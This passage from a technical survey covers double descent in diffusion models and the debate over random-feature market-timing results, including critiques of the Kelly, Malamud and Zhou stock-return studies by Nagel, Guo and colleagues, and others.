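Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, do find a second descent, and explain why others miss it. During training, the network sees each image many times, each time with different noise. Let m be the number of noise draws per image. Urfin and colleagues solved a random-feature model for any m and found that, with p features and n images,

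- the test loss falls until p is about n;
- it then rises, and the size of the rise depends only on p/n;
- it peaks at p = nm, where the model can first fit every noisy copy;
- past the peak it falls to a plateau that is higher than its first minimum.

With m = 1, the curve looks like ordinary regression, and the largest models do best. From m = 2 on, large models start to do worse. When m is infinite, the peak disappears. Farghly and colleagues studied the infinite case, so the two papers agree more than one would expect from their titles.

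Urfin and colleagues call the overfitting "malign". Variance falls past the peak, as in regression, but bias grows. The usual preference for small, smooth fits remains, but it brings the model closer to the function that reproduces the training images. The plateau was highest for the smallest amounts of noise, where the exact solution is closest to copying those images.

The pattern also appeared in U-Nets of 29,000 to 240 million parameters trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels and m = 8 noisy copies of each image, counting one equation per pixel of each copy puts the threshold at about 17 million parameters, and the peak was roughly there. In practice m is around 2,000, so the same count for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would give a threshold of about 300 billion parameters. Real models trained for long enough without regularization are therefore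 likely to sit on the rising part of the curve, well before the peak.

When Urfin and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty in the random-feature model at each size, the test loss fell steadily as p grew. In the U-Nets, stopping at the lowest test loss had the same effect, and a large network stopped early did better than every smaller network trained to the end. These early-stopped networks still showed a double descent in a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Urfin and colleagues suspect that choosing the stopping time by that score would remove it. Drawing fresh noise many times also helps once there is regularization. In early-stopped networks, image quality improved quickly with m and then levelled off.

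So overfitting hurts performance in these experiments, but making the network larger does not, provided that something keeps the network from fitting the training data exactly. The experiments used at most 16,384 small images, and Urfin and colleagues list a test at realistic scale as future work.

### Does the peak matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class double descent as an "edge case", a surprising result that practitioners seldom meet. Their main evidence is that it generally does not appear in the scaling studies of language models from 2020 and 2022 or of vision transformers from 2022, which trained models of many sizes and plotted their loss. They suggest that the reason is regularization, including early stopping and gradient descent's tendency toward simple solutions.

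The observation seems right, but the explanation is open to doubt, at least for language models. Large language models train on far more text than they can reproduce exactly, so their effective complexity is well below n. *Deep Double Descent* predicts steady improvement in that range even without regularization. Scaling studies therefore provide little evidence about the threshold, because their models do not reach it. The translation experiments did show a peak in transformers trained on small datasets without dropout (a common regularizer that randomly switches off units during training).

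In those settings, the two explanations lead to much the same advice for practitioners. The peak is a bigger concern when a network is trained until it fits a small or badly labelled dataset. It is also a bigger concern in adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to deliberately altered images. Nakkiran and colleagues found a prominent peak there even with correct labels. Reusing regularization chosen at one model size is not a safe substitute for tuning it at another, as the CNN experiments with fixed weight decay showed.

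Jeffares and van der Schaar value research on double descent as a stress test for general theories, such as those about memorization and the trade-off between bias and variance, but object to explanations that fit only this one phenomenon. They also credit the research with some practical methods, including a way of setting separate learning rates for different layers, which Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Yilmaz published in 2020. That method came out of work on the peak in test error over training time, where giving each feature a suitable learning rate lined up the separate bias-variance trade-offs, removed the peak and sometimes lowered the test error.

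## Stock-market returns: the original evidence for double ascent

Stock returns are much harder to predict than image labels because they are almost entirely noise and there is only one history on which to test a forecast. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou applied their theory of the Sharpe ratio to stock returns in a July 2022 working paper and published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in January 2024. The numbers below come from the working paper.

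Kelly and Malamud also have ties to AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and they disclose that it "may or may not" use similar methods, so they may have an interest in the result. However, the data are standard, and outside researchers have since rerun the test.

### The test step by step

Kelly and colleagues tried to predict the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 variables, using data from 1926 to 2020. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal had compiled 14 of the variables for a 2008 study, including the dividend-price ratio, inflation and the Treasury bill rate. The 15th is the previous month's market return. Welch and Goyal had concluded that such variables would not have helped an investor to time the market.

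They first divided each return by the standard deviation of the preceding 12 months, and each predictor by its standard deviation up to that date. This takes 36 months of data to start, so the usable sample begins in 1930. The test then ran as follows:

1. Draw 6,000 random lists of 15 weights, which give 12,000 random Fourier features (the sine and cosine of twice each weighted sum of the predictors).
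2. Choose a model size p between 2 and 12,000, and a ridge penalty λ between 0.001 and 1,000. The model uses the first p features.
3. Each month, fit a ridge regression without an intercept to the latest 12 months, forecast the next return and take a position equal to the forecast.
4. Compute the R², average return, volatility and Sharpe ratio over all 1,079 forecast months.
5. Repeat everything with 1,000 independent sets of random weights, and average the results.

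With only 12 training observations, the size ratio can reach 1,000 without much computation. Kelly and colleagues also wanted to show that large models can work in very small samples.

The 1,000 repetitions remove the effect of drawing good or bad features, but the results still depend on one stretch of history because every repetition uses the same 1,079 months of trading.

### The curves

The interpolation threshold is at 12 features, and the curves for weak penalties largely match the theory. With λ = 0.001, which is almost no penalty, R² fell far below zero near the threshold and volatility rose sharply. As the model grew further, R² rose again and volatility fell. The average return rose almost linearly up to 12 features and then stayed flat, as in the theoretical example where larger models include more of the signal but recover a smaller share of it. With stronger penalties, the average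 return rose more slowly and kept rising to much larger model sizes.

The Sharpe ratio dipped only briefly near the threshold, and only with weak penalties. For large models it generally exceeded 0.4 per year. With a large penalty, R² was positive at almost every model size.

Double ascent occurs in market data, but the spike and recovery in volatility would appear even if the predictors were useless, as in the no-signal case. Any evidence of forecasting ability has to come from the average return. But the market rose over these decades, so a strategy that mostly held stocks would have made money without any forecasting ability.

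Kelly and colleagues therefore regressed each strategy's returns on the market's. The intercept, called alpha, is the average return that market exposure does not explain. Dividing alpha by the volatility of the unexplained part of the returns gives the information ratio. For large models, the annualized information ratio was around 0.3, with t-statistics for alpha from 2.6 to 2.9 depending on the penalty (about 2 is the usual cutoff for significance).

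The largest model rarely held a short position in the market. It also cut its position to about zero before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, missing only the short one in 1945. The paper doesn't report how often the position was near zero when no recession followed, so we can't tell how reliable a warning it was.

Kelly and colleagues also compare the positions of their two most extreme models. One has 12,000 features and a penalty of 1,000, and the other has about two features (a size ratio of 0.2) and a penalty of 0.001. Their positions have a correlation of 84.5%, so most of the timing pattern was already present in the tiny model. If the tiny model's positions are averages over the 1,000 draws, as the large model's are, that averaging is a form of shrinkage, much like averaging fits over subsets of the data.

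### A plain regression with 15 variables

The most informative comparison is with ordinary linear regression on the 15 original predictors. The 12,000-feature model in the table has a penalty of 1,000. Information ratios are relative to the market, and the paper gives them only for the two most heavily penalised models.

| Strategy | R², 12-month window | Sharpe ratio, 12-month | Information ratio, 12-month | R², 60-month window | Sharpe ratio, 60-month | Information ratio, 60-month |
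|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | | 0.50 | | | 0.50 | |
| 15 variables, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | | −97% | 0.00 | |
| 15 variables, λ = 0.001 | −3,418% | −0.12 | | −66% | −0.02 | |
| 15 variables, λ = 10 | −10% | 0.29 | | −1% | 0.49 | |
| 15 variables, λ = 1,000 | −4% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 12,000 features | 1% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0% | 0.42 | 0.25 |

With 12-month windows, nearly all of the improvement comes from shrinkage. The penalty alone raises the Sharpe ratio of the 15-variable regression from −0.11 to 0.46. Going from 15 variables to 12,000 features then adds 0.01, or nothing if the large model's ratio is 0.46, as the paper's text reports. Relative to the market, the penalized 15-variable regression does slightly better than the large model, with an information ratio of 0.33 against 0.31.

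The setup exaggerates the effect of the penalty, because 15 variables and 12 observations put the unpenalised regression just past the threshold, where shrinkage matters most. That regression did far worse than the linear theory suggests. For independent predictors with little or no signal, the exact formulas give an R² of about −600% for the 12-month window and −34% for the 60-month window. The actual values were −9,764% and −97%, presumably because the real predictors are correlated and drift slowly, so their values in a new month often fall outside the range of the training window.

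The 15-variable regression also may not count as a small model. Kelly and colleagues prove that ridge regression on random *linear* features (weighted sums without the sine and cosine) gives the same forecasts as ridge regression on the 15 variables when the number of features is very large. One could therefore attribute the same forecasts to 15 parameters or to a million. The difference between the last two rows of the table comes more from the nonlinearity of the features than from their number.

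The penalty of 1,000 is moderate for the large model but very heavy for the plain regression. Kelly and colleagues rescale each random feature to a standard deviation of 1 within the training window, so the 12,000 features add at least about 1,000 to the average diagonal entry of XX'/n, which is as much as the penalty adds. The plain regression's 15 predictors add a small fraction of that, so under this penalty its forecast should be close to a weighted average of the last 12 returns.

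The nonlinear strategy has an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the heavily penalised linear regression, with a t-statistic of 2.5. This information ratio and the two Sharpe ratios imply a correlation of about 0.55 between the two strategies' returns, so they make money in partly different months. The nonlinear strategy's returns have a skewness of 2.48, against −0.05 for the linear one, so its extreme months were mostly gains.

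Kelly and colleagues also stress that its worst month was a loss of only 1.23 standard deviations, against 2.43 for the linear strategy and 4.48 for the market. This comparison is less useful because the unit must be the market's standard deviation, so a strategy with small positions has small losses. The unit can't be each strategy's own standard deviation, because the paper's table gives a loss of 98 for the unpenalised regression, and in a sample of 1,079 months no value can lie more than about 33 of the sample's standard deviations from the mean.

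In the 60-month results, the 12,000-feature model's ranking depends on the performance measure. It has the lowest Sharpe ratio among the penalised models with λ of 10 or more, while the linear regression with λ = 10 nearly matches the market's Sharpe ratio. But the 12,000-feature model has a higher information ratio, at 0.25 (t = 2.3), than the linear regression with λ = 1,000, at 0.10 (t = 0.9).

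The Sharpe ratios of the two models with λ = 1,000 fell slightly when the window was five times as long, from 0.46 to 0.44 and from 0.47 to 0.42. More data should help a well-tuned model if the relation between predictors and returns is stable, so the declines hint that the strategies were exploiting short-lived patterns. The evidence is weak because the changes are small and Kelly and colleagues did not tune the penalty separately for each window.

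### Which number is the improvement?

In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues describe 0.47 as the improvement in the Sharpe ratio over holding the market, with t-statistics near 3. But in their table, 0.47 is the large model's own Sharpe ratio, with a t-statistic of 4.46, and the market's is 0.50. The t-statistic near 3 is for the information ratio of 0.31. In their slides, they describe the result more carefully, reporting a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the large models and a t-statistic of 2.9 for alpha.

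A strategy with a lower Sharpe ratio than the market can still be useful if it earns its returns at other times. The table implies a correlation of about 0.36 between the large model's returns and the market's. An investor who combined the two in the best proportions, which are known only in hindsight, would have had an annual Sharpe ratio of √(0.50² + 0.31²), or about 0.59, which is about 0.09 higher than the market's. The same calculation for the heavily penalised 15-variable regression gives 0.60.

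(The "market" here already involves some timing. Because of the scaling by recent volatility, it holds less stock after turbulent periods. Kelly and colleagues report that their conclusions do not change if they leave returns unscaled.)

### Weaker results after 1975, and the limits of one history

Kelly and colleagues split the test period into 1930–1974 and 1975–2020. The curves had the same shapes in both periods, but average returns were about half as large in the second. Volatility was about the same, so the information ratios roughly halved too. From about 1968, the strategy bought less often and took smaller positions.

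Large models had information ratios of roughly 0.4 in the first half of the sample and 0.2 in the second. Over 46 years, a ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.4, so the later period alone would have been weak evidence. In a variant by Guo and colleagues that includes an intercept, the 12,000-feature model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 after 1975, compared with 0.56 for the market.

Even the full period is short for comparing strategies. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio this small is about one divided by the square root of the number of years, or roughly 0.1 for 90 years of data. The gaps between 0.50, 0.47 and 0.46 are far smaller, although a comparison of two strategies can be somewhat more precise if their returns are correlated.

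The curves can also look more precise than they are. Averaging over 1,000 draws makes them smooth, but every point comes from the same sequence of returns. If that sequence happened to favour a certain timing pattern, every model that follows the pattern looks good. The positions of the two most extreme models are highly correlated, so the different sizes provide little independent evidence.

The coefficients are tested out of sample, since each forecast uses only earlier data, but the choice of predictors was not fully out of sample. Welch and Goyal took the predictors from earlier research, and those researchers had picked them partly because they seemed to predict returns in some of the same decades. This probably favours all of the models in the table, so it casts more doubt on the absolute results than on the comparison between model sizes.

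*The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, a follow-up paper by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), reports the same rising pattern for international stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. This adds some evidence, but these markets share much of their history with US stocks, so they don't amount to several independent tests.

Researchers disagree about what the US result means. Stefan Nagel argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) that with such short windows the forecast is little more than an average of recent returns. Malamud and Kelly reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the criticisms have little bearing on their findings.

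### From one index to thousands of stocks

The cross-section of stocks provides much more data than a single index, since every month brings returns on a large number of companies. Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *APT or “AIPT”?*, use it to ask whether portfolios built from many more parameters than months of data do better than small ones. Kelly and Malamud are among the authors, and both again disclose ties to AQR. (Didisheim and colleagues circulated an earlier version in 2024.)

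They start from 130 characteristics of each US stock, such as its size, its valuation and its recent return. Random Fourier features turn these into new scores. Each score defines a portfolio, called a factor, which holds every stock in proportion to its score and sells short those with negative scores. The parameters are the weights on the factors, so p is the number of factors and n the number of months. The weights are

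(F'F/n + λI)^(-1) f,

where F is the table of factor returns, with one row per month, and f is the list of average factor returns. This is the same as a ridge regression whose outcome is 1 in every month. The solution is a portfolio that tries to earn a steady return.

Didisheim and colleagues trained on the latest 360 months and measured returns from January 1993 to 2023. They varied the number of factors from 36 to 360,000 and the penalty from 0.00001 to 10, and averaged the results over 20 random draws.

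With small penalties, the Sharpe ratio again dipped near p = n, as volatility spiked, and then rose well past its earlier level. The largest models with small penalties reached an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.7, roughly 2.6 times that of models with fewer factors than months. They also better explained the average returns of 153 known trading strategies. The pricing error, a measure of the returns a model leaves unexplained, fell from 0.54 for small models to 0.22.

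Standard models with a handful of factors did much worse over the years for which all of them have data. A six-factor model based on the work of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.74. Didisheim and colleagues then built 360,000 nonlinear factors from only the five characteristics behind that model, and the Sharpe ratio rose to between 1.93 and 2.50, depending on the penalty. The larger model did much better with the same inputs, which the market-timing study could not show.

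The largest model's Sharpe ratio also rose with the length of the training window, from 1.9 with 12 months of data to 2.9 with 60, 3.3 with 120 and 3.7 with 360. One would expect this if the model is learning a fairly stable relation. The market-timing table shows a slight decline instead.

Much of the Sharpe ratio of 3.7 comes from small companies. When Didisheim and colleagues estimated the model separately for each size group, it was about 1.6 for the largest stocks, roughly 400 companies, and 1.8 for the next group. Those are still high, and large models beat small ones in every size group. But the returns leave out trading costs, which are highest for the smallest stocks, so an investor could not have achieved 3.7 in practice.

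The Sharpe ratios also benefit from hindsight, because researchers had singled out many of the 130 characteristics for predicting returns in data that overlap with the test period. Large and small models that use the same characteristics share this advantage, so it explains the high Sharpe ratios better than it explains the gain from size.

Didisheim and colleagues also tested whether a few principal components, the combinations along which the factor returns vary most, would be enough. Five components gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.3, and 25 gave 2.9. Adding components with little variance usually helped and never hurt, whereas in the simplest regression models such components add mostly noise. Didisheim and colleagues take this as evidence that many small sources of return exist. According to their theory, if a few factors dominated, adding thousands more would not improve performance.

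The gains from size eventually level off. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Nima Afsharhajari and Jonathan Yu-Meng Li, who were not involved in the original study, extended the test to 432 million candidate factors, with 180-month windows. The minimum-norm portfolio's Sharpe ratio ended at about 3.53, between the 3.3 and 3.7 that Didisheim and colleagues found with 120 and 360 months, but had largely stopped rising well before the largest size. Their sparse portfolio, which needs at most 180 factors at a time, reached 3.59.

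## Re-analyses of the stock-market result

The market-timing test has drawn more criticism than the portfolios of individual stocks. Its largest model fitted 12,000 coefficients to 12 monthly returns and still had an information ratio of about 0.3 against the market. Since 2023 several researchers have tried to explain that profit. Malamud and Kelly replied to them in July 2025 and revised the reply in November. In *Virtue of Complexity*, prepared for a seminar at Seoul National University, 양 (2025) compared the July version with three of the critiques point by point.

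### The forecast as a weighted sum of twelve returns

Stefan Nagel, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, starts from the formula for the minimum-norm forecast in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. Let Z be the table of features for the 12 training months, r the column of returns that followed them, and z the list of today's features. The forecast is

z'Z'(ZZ')^(-1) r.

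Everything in front of r is a list of 12 weights, so the forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 returns. The weights depend only on the predictors (one of which is the previous month's return). This is true of linear regression in general, and Nagel does not object to it. With decades of data, the weights would be larger for past months when conditions resembled today's, and the forecast would reflect what happened after them. He objects that a 12-month window contains no such months.

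Kelly and colleagues double each weighted sum of the predictors before taking its sine and cosine. With thousands of features, the kernel, which measures the similarity between two months, therefore approaches e^(−2D²), where D is the distance between their 15 predictor values. The forecast becomes k'K^(-1) r, where k lists today's similarity to each training month, K holds the similarities among the training months, and r lists the training returns. Most of the predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio, move slowly, so the most similar months are the most recent ones.

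A simplified example shows how this affects the weights. Suppose erratic predictors add a fixed amount to the squared distance between two months, and slow-moving predictors add an amount that grows with the time between them. The two amounts are set so that today's similarity to the previous month is 0.40 and falls by a fifth with each month further back. In the right half of the table, every predictor has twice the variance, which doubles all the squared distances.

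| Months back | Similarity | Weight on the return that followed | Similarity, variance doubled | Weight, variance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| All 12 months | | 0.60 | | 0.28 |

The weights are positive and largest for the latest return, so the strategy is a bet that recent returns will continue, known as momentum. When the predictors become more volatile, all the weights shrink and so does the position. Nagel therefore describes the strategy as volatility-timed momentum. Both properties follow from how the predictors move, whether or not momentum is profitable.

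The weights in the table add up to less than 1 even though there is no explicit penalty. This is the effect of the hidden penalty in the random-feature theory, and Malamud and Kelly also emphasize the "unique effects of implicit regularization" in their reply. The two sides agree that the large model shrinks its forecasts by itself.

The kernel result does not cover the original design, because Kelly and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the training window. Nagel has no formula for this case, but he finds that multiplying the kernel forecast by 1.69 closely reproduces the original. The correlation between the two methods is 0.99 for the weights on the latest return and 0.93 for the forecasts. Hasan Fallahgoul of Monash University has since shown that this rescaling distorts the kernel no matter how many features the model has. Nagel's comparison suggests that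 in this dataset the distortion is mostly a change of scale.

### A momentum rule in place of 12,000 features

Nagel then wrote down a rule that needs no regression at all. The position is

(0.05/v) × (12·r₁ + 11·r₂ + … + 1·r₁₂)/78,

where r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₁₂ is the oldest of the 12, and v is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. He compared the rule with the 12,000-feature model without a penalty and with the kernel forecast. The table also includes a second test, on artificial returns.

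| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic of alpha | Information ratio, artificial returns | t-statistic, artificial returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.26 | 2.4 | −0.19 | −1.8 |
| Kernel forecast | 0.31 | 2.9 | −0.19 | −1.8 |
| Momentum rule | 0.39 | 3.7 | −0.43 | −4.1 |

The 12,000-feature model does slightly worse here than in the original study, where its information ratio was 0.30. Nagel did not divide returns by their recent volatility, because doing so can create predictability where there is none. If the expected return is constant, the scaled return is higher after calm periods, and a model can learn that. In his simulations, a strategy designed to exploit the effect had an information ratio of about 0.25, but the random-feature model captured only about 0.05.

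When Nagel controls for the kernel strategy as well as the market, the large model's alpha is zero (t = −0.1). This is weak evidence about momentum, because the large model and the kernel strategy make almost identical forecasts. Controlling for the momentum rule is more informative, and reduces the alpha by about two thirds, from 0.034 to 0.012, and the t-statistic to 0.9. The rule does not account for all of the alpha, but the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three strategies made nearly all of their gains before the 1970s.

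The derivation also explains why the strategy cuts its position before recessions, which Kelly and colleagues had presented as something the model learned. The predictors tend to be less volatile outside recessions, and the weights are larger when the predictors are less volatile.

To create artificial returns, Nagel added a simulated series to the actual ones. Each month's simulated shock has a standard deviation of 10%, about twice the market's volatility, and a fifth of it reverses in each of the next two months. Recent returns then predicted the opposite of what they had before, but the large model still put positive weights on them and lost money.

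This test shows that a 12-month fit cannot tell momentum from reversal, but it doesn't show a defect specific to random features. The correlation between one month's artificial return and the next is only about −0.1, and 12 observations estimate such a correlation with an error of about 0.3, so no method could have reliably detected the reversal within the window.

According to 양, Malamud and Kelly find the failure natural, since Nagel changed the outcome and left the predictors as they were. They also call the momentum rule a "distillation" of the large model. The complaint about hindsight is fair, because Nagel designed the rule to imitate weights he had already seen, and an investor in 1930 would have had no particular reason to choose it. But the word "distillation" implies that the large model first extracted something from the data. The kernel formula makes that unlikely, because the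 pattern of weights would be the same if momentum had lost money throughout. Malamud and Kelly can still defend the claim that the volatility of the predictors helped to time the market, which is narrower than the claim that the model discovered a nonlinear relation between predictors and returns.

Kelly and colleagues had themselves tested a momentum strategy that divides the average of the last 12 returns by their standard deviation, and found that it did not explain the large model's alpha. That strategy has no counterpart to v.

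### How much twelve months can teach

Nagel's other argument does not involve kernels. Suppose that returns depend on p independent predictors of equal variance, that the total signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², and that the model includes every predictor. With n observations and p above n, the Sharpe ratio of the unpenalised strategy is approximately given by

SR² = (n/p) / (σ²[1 + (p + 2 + σ²p)/(p − n − 1)] + 3 − n/p).

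Nagel sets σ = 5, so the predictors explain just under 4% of the variance of returns. An investor who knew the coefficients would have a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19, or 0.67 per year. With 50 observations and 1,000 predictors, the estimated strategy has a monthly ratio of 0.0084. With the original study's 12 observations and 12,000 predictors, the formula gives 0.0012 per month, or about 0.004 per year. Even without noise, the annual ratio would be only 0.06, because 12 observations identify the coefficients along only 12 of 12,000 directions.

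An information ratio of 0.3 is far outside this range. Nagel concludes that it cannot come from patterns the model learned in 12 months. Fallahgoul reaches a similar conclusion using bounds from information theory on what any method can learn from samples this small. Nagel also points out that more frequent data would not help much. If the predictors hardly change within a month, daily returns only divide the same few observations into smaller pieces.

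But this conclusion depends on the signal being spread thinly over all the predictors. If a single known predictor carries all of it, with the same σ of 5, least squares on 12 observations gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.35. If that predictor explains only 1% of the variance, which is more realistic, the ratio is about 0.10. So a short sample does not by itself rule out a profit of the size reported, but such a profit would require an unusually strong signal in very few directions.

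Malamud and Kelly appeal to a similar idea. Kilic (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, reports that they distinguish nominal complexity, the ratio of features to observations, from effective complexity. In their account, whether performance rises with nominal complexity depends on "concentration and alignment", roughly how strong the signal is and how it is spread over the predictors. In the reply's abstract, they also stress "the importance of limits to learning", meaning the gap between the predictability that exists and the part an investor can recover from a limited sample. In the earlier worked example of the theory, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.354 with known coefficients and 0.052 with the best estimated model.

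If the signal lies in a few directions, the large model succeeds by approximating a small model in those directions, as it did in the hidden-variable examples. In that case, the advice to use the largest model one can compute no longer follows in general. Both sides now accept that the number of features is a poor guide to how flexible the model is. With 12 observations, the model's effective degrees of freedom cannot exceed 12, whether it has 100 features or 12,000.

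Nagel accepts that a large model will often beat a small one that leaves out relevant predictors. In his simulations, where the true model has 1,000 predictors, the largest fitted model performs best, and the best Bayesian shrinkage removes the dip at p = n. He disputes only that this advantage explains profits from such short windows.

Nagel is more favourable to the portfolios of individual stocks that Didisheim and colleagues built. The same algebra shows that their portfolio weight for a stock is an average of past returns on stocks with similar characteristics, with less weight on months when similar stocks moved sharply together. With 12 months of data, the closest match to a stock is usually the same stock a few months ago, so the strategy again resembles momentum. With 360 months, the estimator can match it to other stocks that had the same characteristics decades earlier. He takes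 the much higher Sharpe ratio with 360 months as evidence that those models do learn.

### Leaving out the intercept

Kelly and colleagues fitted their regressions without an intercept, although the market's average return is positive. Jonathan Berk of Stanford criticised this in 2023. Daniel Buncic of Stockholm University reported in 2025 that performance no longer rises with model size when the regressions include an intercept and the forecasts from the random draws are combined differently.

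Guo and colleagues quote the reply's defence of leaving out the intercept, that "the monthly mean return is close to zero", at 0.007. They answer that the regressions use returns divided by recent volatility, which average 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5. That corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.55, which is not negligible. Yang reports a second defence, in which Malamud and Kelly say they left out the intercept to stop the model from following the recent average return, which amounts to momentum.

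With an unpenalised intercept, the weights on past returns always sum to 1, because if all 12 returns in the regression are identical, the forecast must equal that return. Without an intercept, the weights can sum to less, and in the stylised case their sum fell from 0.60 to 0.28 as the predictors became more volatile. An intercept therefore removes most of the model's ability to scale the position with predictor volatility, and the forecast stays close to an average of the last 12 returns.

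Guo and colleagues ran the test both ways. They also ran a third version, without an intercept, in which they subtracted each feature's average over the training window. This gives the same slopes as including an intercept, but the forecast omits the average return, so it isolates what the features add. In the table, t-statistics are for alpha, and the market's Sharpe ratio is 0.51.

| Strategy, 1931–2020 | Sharpe, with intercept | t, with intercept | Sharpe, no intercept | t, no intercept | t, no intercept, after also controlling for the 12-month average | Sharpe, features alone |
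|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 12 returns | 0.43 | 2.7 | | | | |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.45 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| 12,000 features, λ = 10⁹ | 0.43 | 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 15 variables, λ = 1,000 | 0.43 | 2.7 | 0.46 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −0.18 |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the headline result holds when an intercept is added. But taking a position equal to the average of the last 12 returns does nearly as well, and once they control for that strategy, no version with an intercept has a t-statistic above 1.5. The features alone contribute little. Their alpha has a t-statistic of at most 1.7, and for λ = 1,000 their Sharpe ratio after 1975 is zero.

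The results without an intercept are harder to dismiss. At λ = 1,000 the strategy's returns have a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the 12-month average, compared with 0.97 when the model includes an intercept. This supports the claim that omitting the intercept keeps the model from behaving like plain momentum. After controlling for the average, the t-statistic is 1.8 or 1.9, just below the usual cutoff. Guo and colleagues attribute the market-timing ability to the historical average, but their figures suggest that something else also contributes, most likely the volatility scaling. They also tested a position of 1/v, which ignores past returns. Its alpha had a t-statistic of 2.1 over the whole period and 0.2 after 1975.

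### Double descent without a signal

If the predictors are useless, all the true coefficients are zero, and the excess risk in the formulas for independent inputs consists only of variance. For 12 observations, it is σ² at 6 features, infinite at 12, σ² again at 24, 0.11σ² at 120 and 0.001σ² at 12,000. The curve has a peak and a second descent even though there is nothing to learn. Beyond 12 features, the model improves only because its coefficients shrink toward their true value of zero.

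More shrinkage is always better in this case, because λ* = σ²γ/r² goes to infinity as r² goes to zero. In that limit, with an unpenalised intercept, the forecast is the average return in the training window.

Guo and colleagues find this shape in the market data. With windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, the error of the unpenalised model spikes at p = n and then declines. A model with a penalty of 10⁹ has a lower error at every size, almost identical to that of the historical average. Similarly, Elmore and Strauss (2025) report that forecasts from heavily penalised random features have a 97.5% correlation with the average of the last 12 returns. In their tests, larger models did no better than ordinary ridge regression.

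The unpenalised model does not fit the formula as well. At 12,000 features, its squared error is still about 1% above that of the historical average, ten times the gap predicted by the formula for independent inputs. Random features of 15 variables are far from independent, and as their number grows, the forecast converges to the kernel forecast, not the average. Guo and colleagues note that the empirical curves flatten. Their description of the unpenalised model as converging to the historical average is therefore only approximately right, and the correlation between the two strategies' returns is 0.86.

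Guo and colleagues also object that Kelly and colleagues chose their penalty of 1,000 using the full sample, whereas an investor would have had to choose it each month from past data. Guo and colleagues do this by fitting on 11 months and checking the forecast for the 12th, and the procedure picks the largest penalty they allow, 10⁹, in 48% of months. They read this as a sign that the predictors are useless, but it is weak evidence because each choice depends on a single noisy return and will often land on one extreme or the other. The resulting strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, the same as the historical average.

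### Do the real predictors matter?

Guo and colleagues tested the predictors more directly by replacing the block of features used for each forecast with a block of the same length from a randomly chosen period, while leaving the returns in place. The substitutes have the same persistence as the real features but no connection to the returns. Across 100 repetitions, the Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the real predictors, and the t-statistic for alpha averaged 2.9, against 2.8 for the real data. A t-statistic near 3, which looked like strong evidence in the original study, therefore appears even when the predictors contain no information about returns.

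Malamud and Kelly report the opposite. According to 양, when they replaced the real predictors with fake ones that had the same persistence and covariance but were unrelated to returns, the forecasting power disappeared.

The disagreement probably comes from the intercept. Guo and colleagues include one, which keeps their forecasts near the 12-month average whatever the predictors are, so shuffling the predictors can do little harm. Malamud and Kelly defend leaving out the intercept, which suggests that their test had none. If so, the weights depend on how volatile the predictors are at each moment, and fake predictors whose calm and turbulent periods come at the wrong times would lose this part of the strategy. Both findings would then be consistent with Nagel's account.

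One experiment could separate the explanations by using random predictors whose volatility rises and falls month by month with that of the real ones. If these fake predictors made as much money as the real ones, the profits would come from volatility timing. If they made less, something in the levels of the real predictors must matter. Neither the shuffling test nor the fake predictors that 양 describes hold the timing of volatility fixed.

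The predictors do better with longer windows. With 120 months and a low penalty, the alpha in Guo and colleagues' test is significant at the 5% level after they control for the historical average. When they choose the penalty by cross-validation, the t-statistic is 1.9, and the result ranks at only the 74th percentile of results from shuffled predictors.

### Averaging over random draws

Kelly and colleagues computed a Sharpe ratio for each of their 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the ratios. Berk objected that no investor can earn such an average. Buncic instead averaged the 1,000 forecasts and measured the performance of the single strategy based on the average forecast.

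The order of averaging matters a lot for small models. Suppose each strategy earns 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 from movements that all the feature sets share and 4 from its own random weights. The total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each Sharpe ratio is 0.3, and so is their average. Averaging the positions first cancels nearly all the variation from the random weights and raises the ratio to about 0.5. A model with 12,000 features gains almost nothing, because any two large feature sets produce nearly the same forecasts. The original method therefore puts small models at a disadvantage and makes the curve rise more steeply.

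Berk's objection is correct but minor, since an investor who picked one set at random could expect about the reported ratio, and averaging the forecasts would normally do better. Buncic's is more serious because it changes the ranking. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, his small models have much higher Sharpe ratios than Kelly and colleagues reported for their largest.

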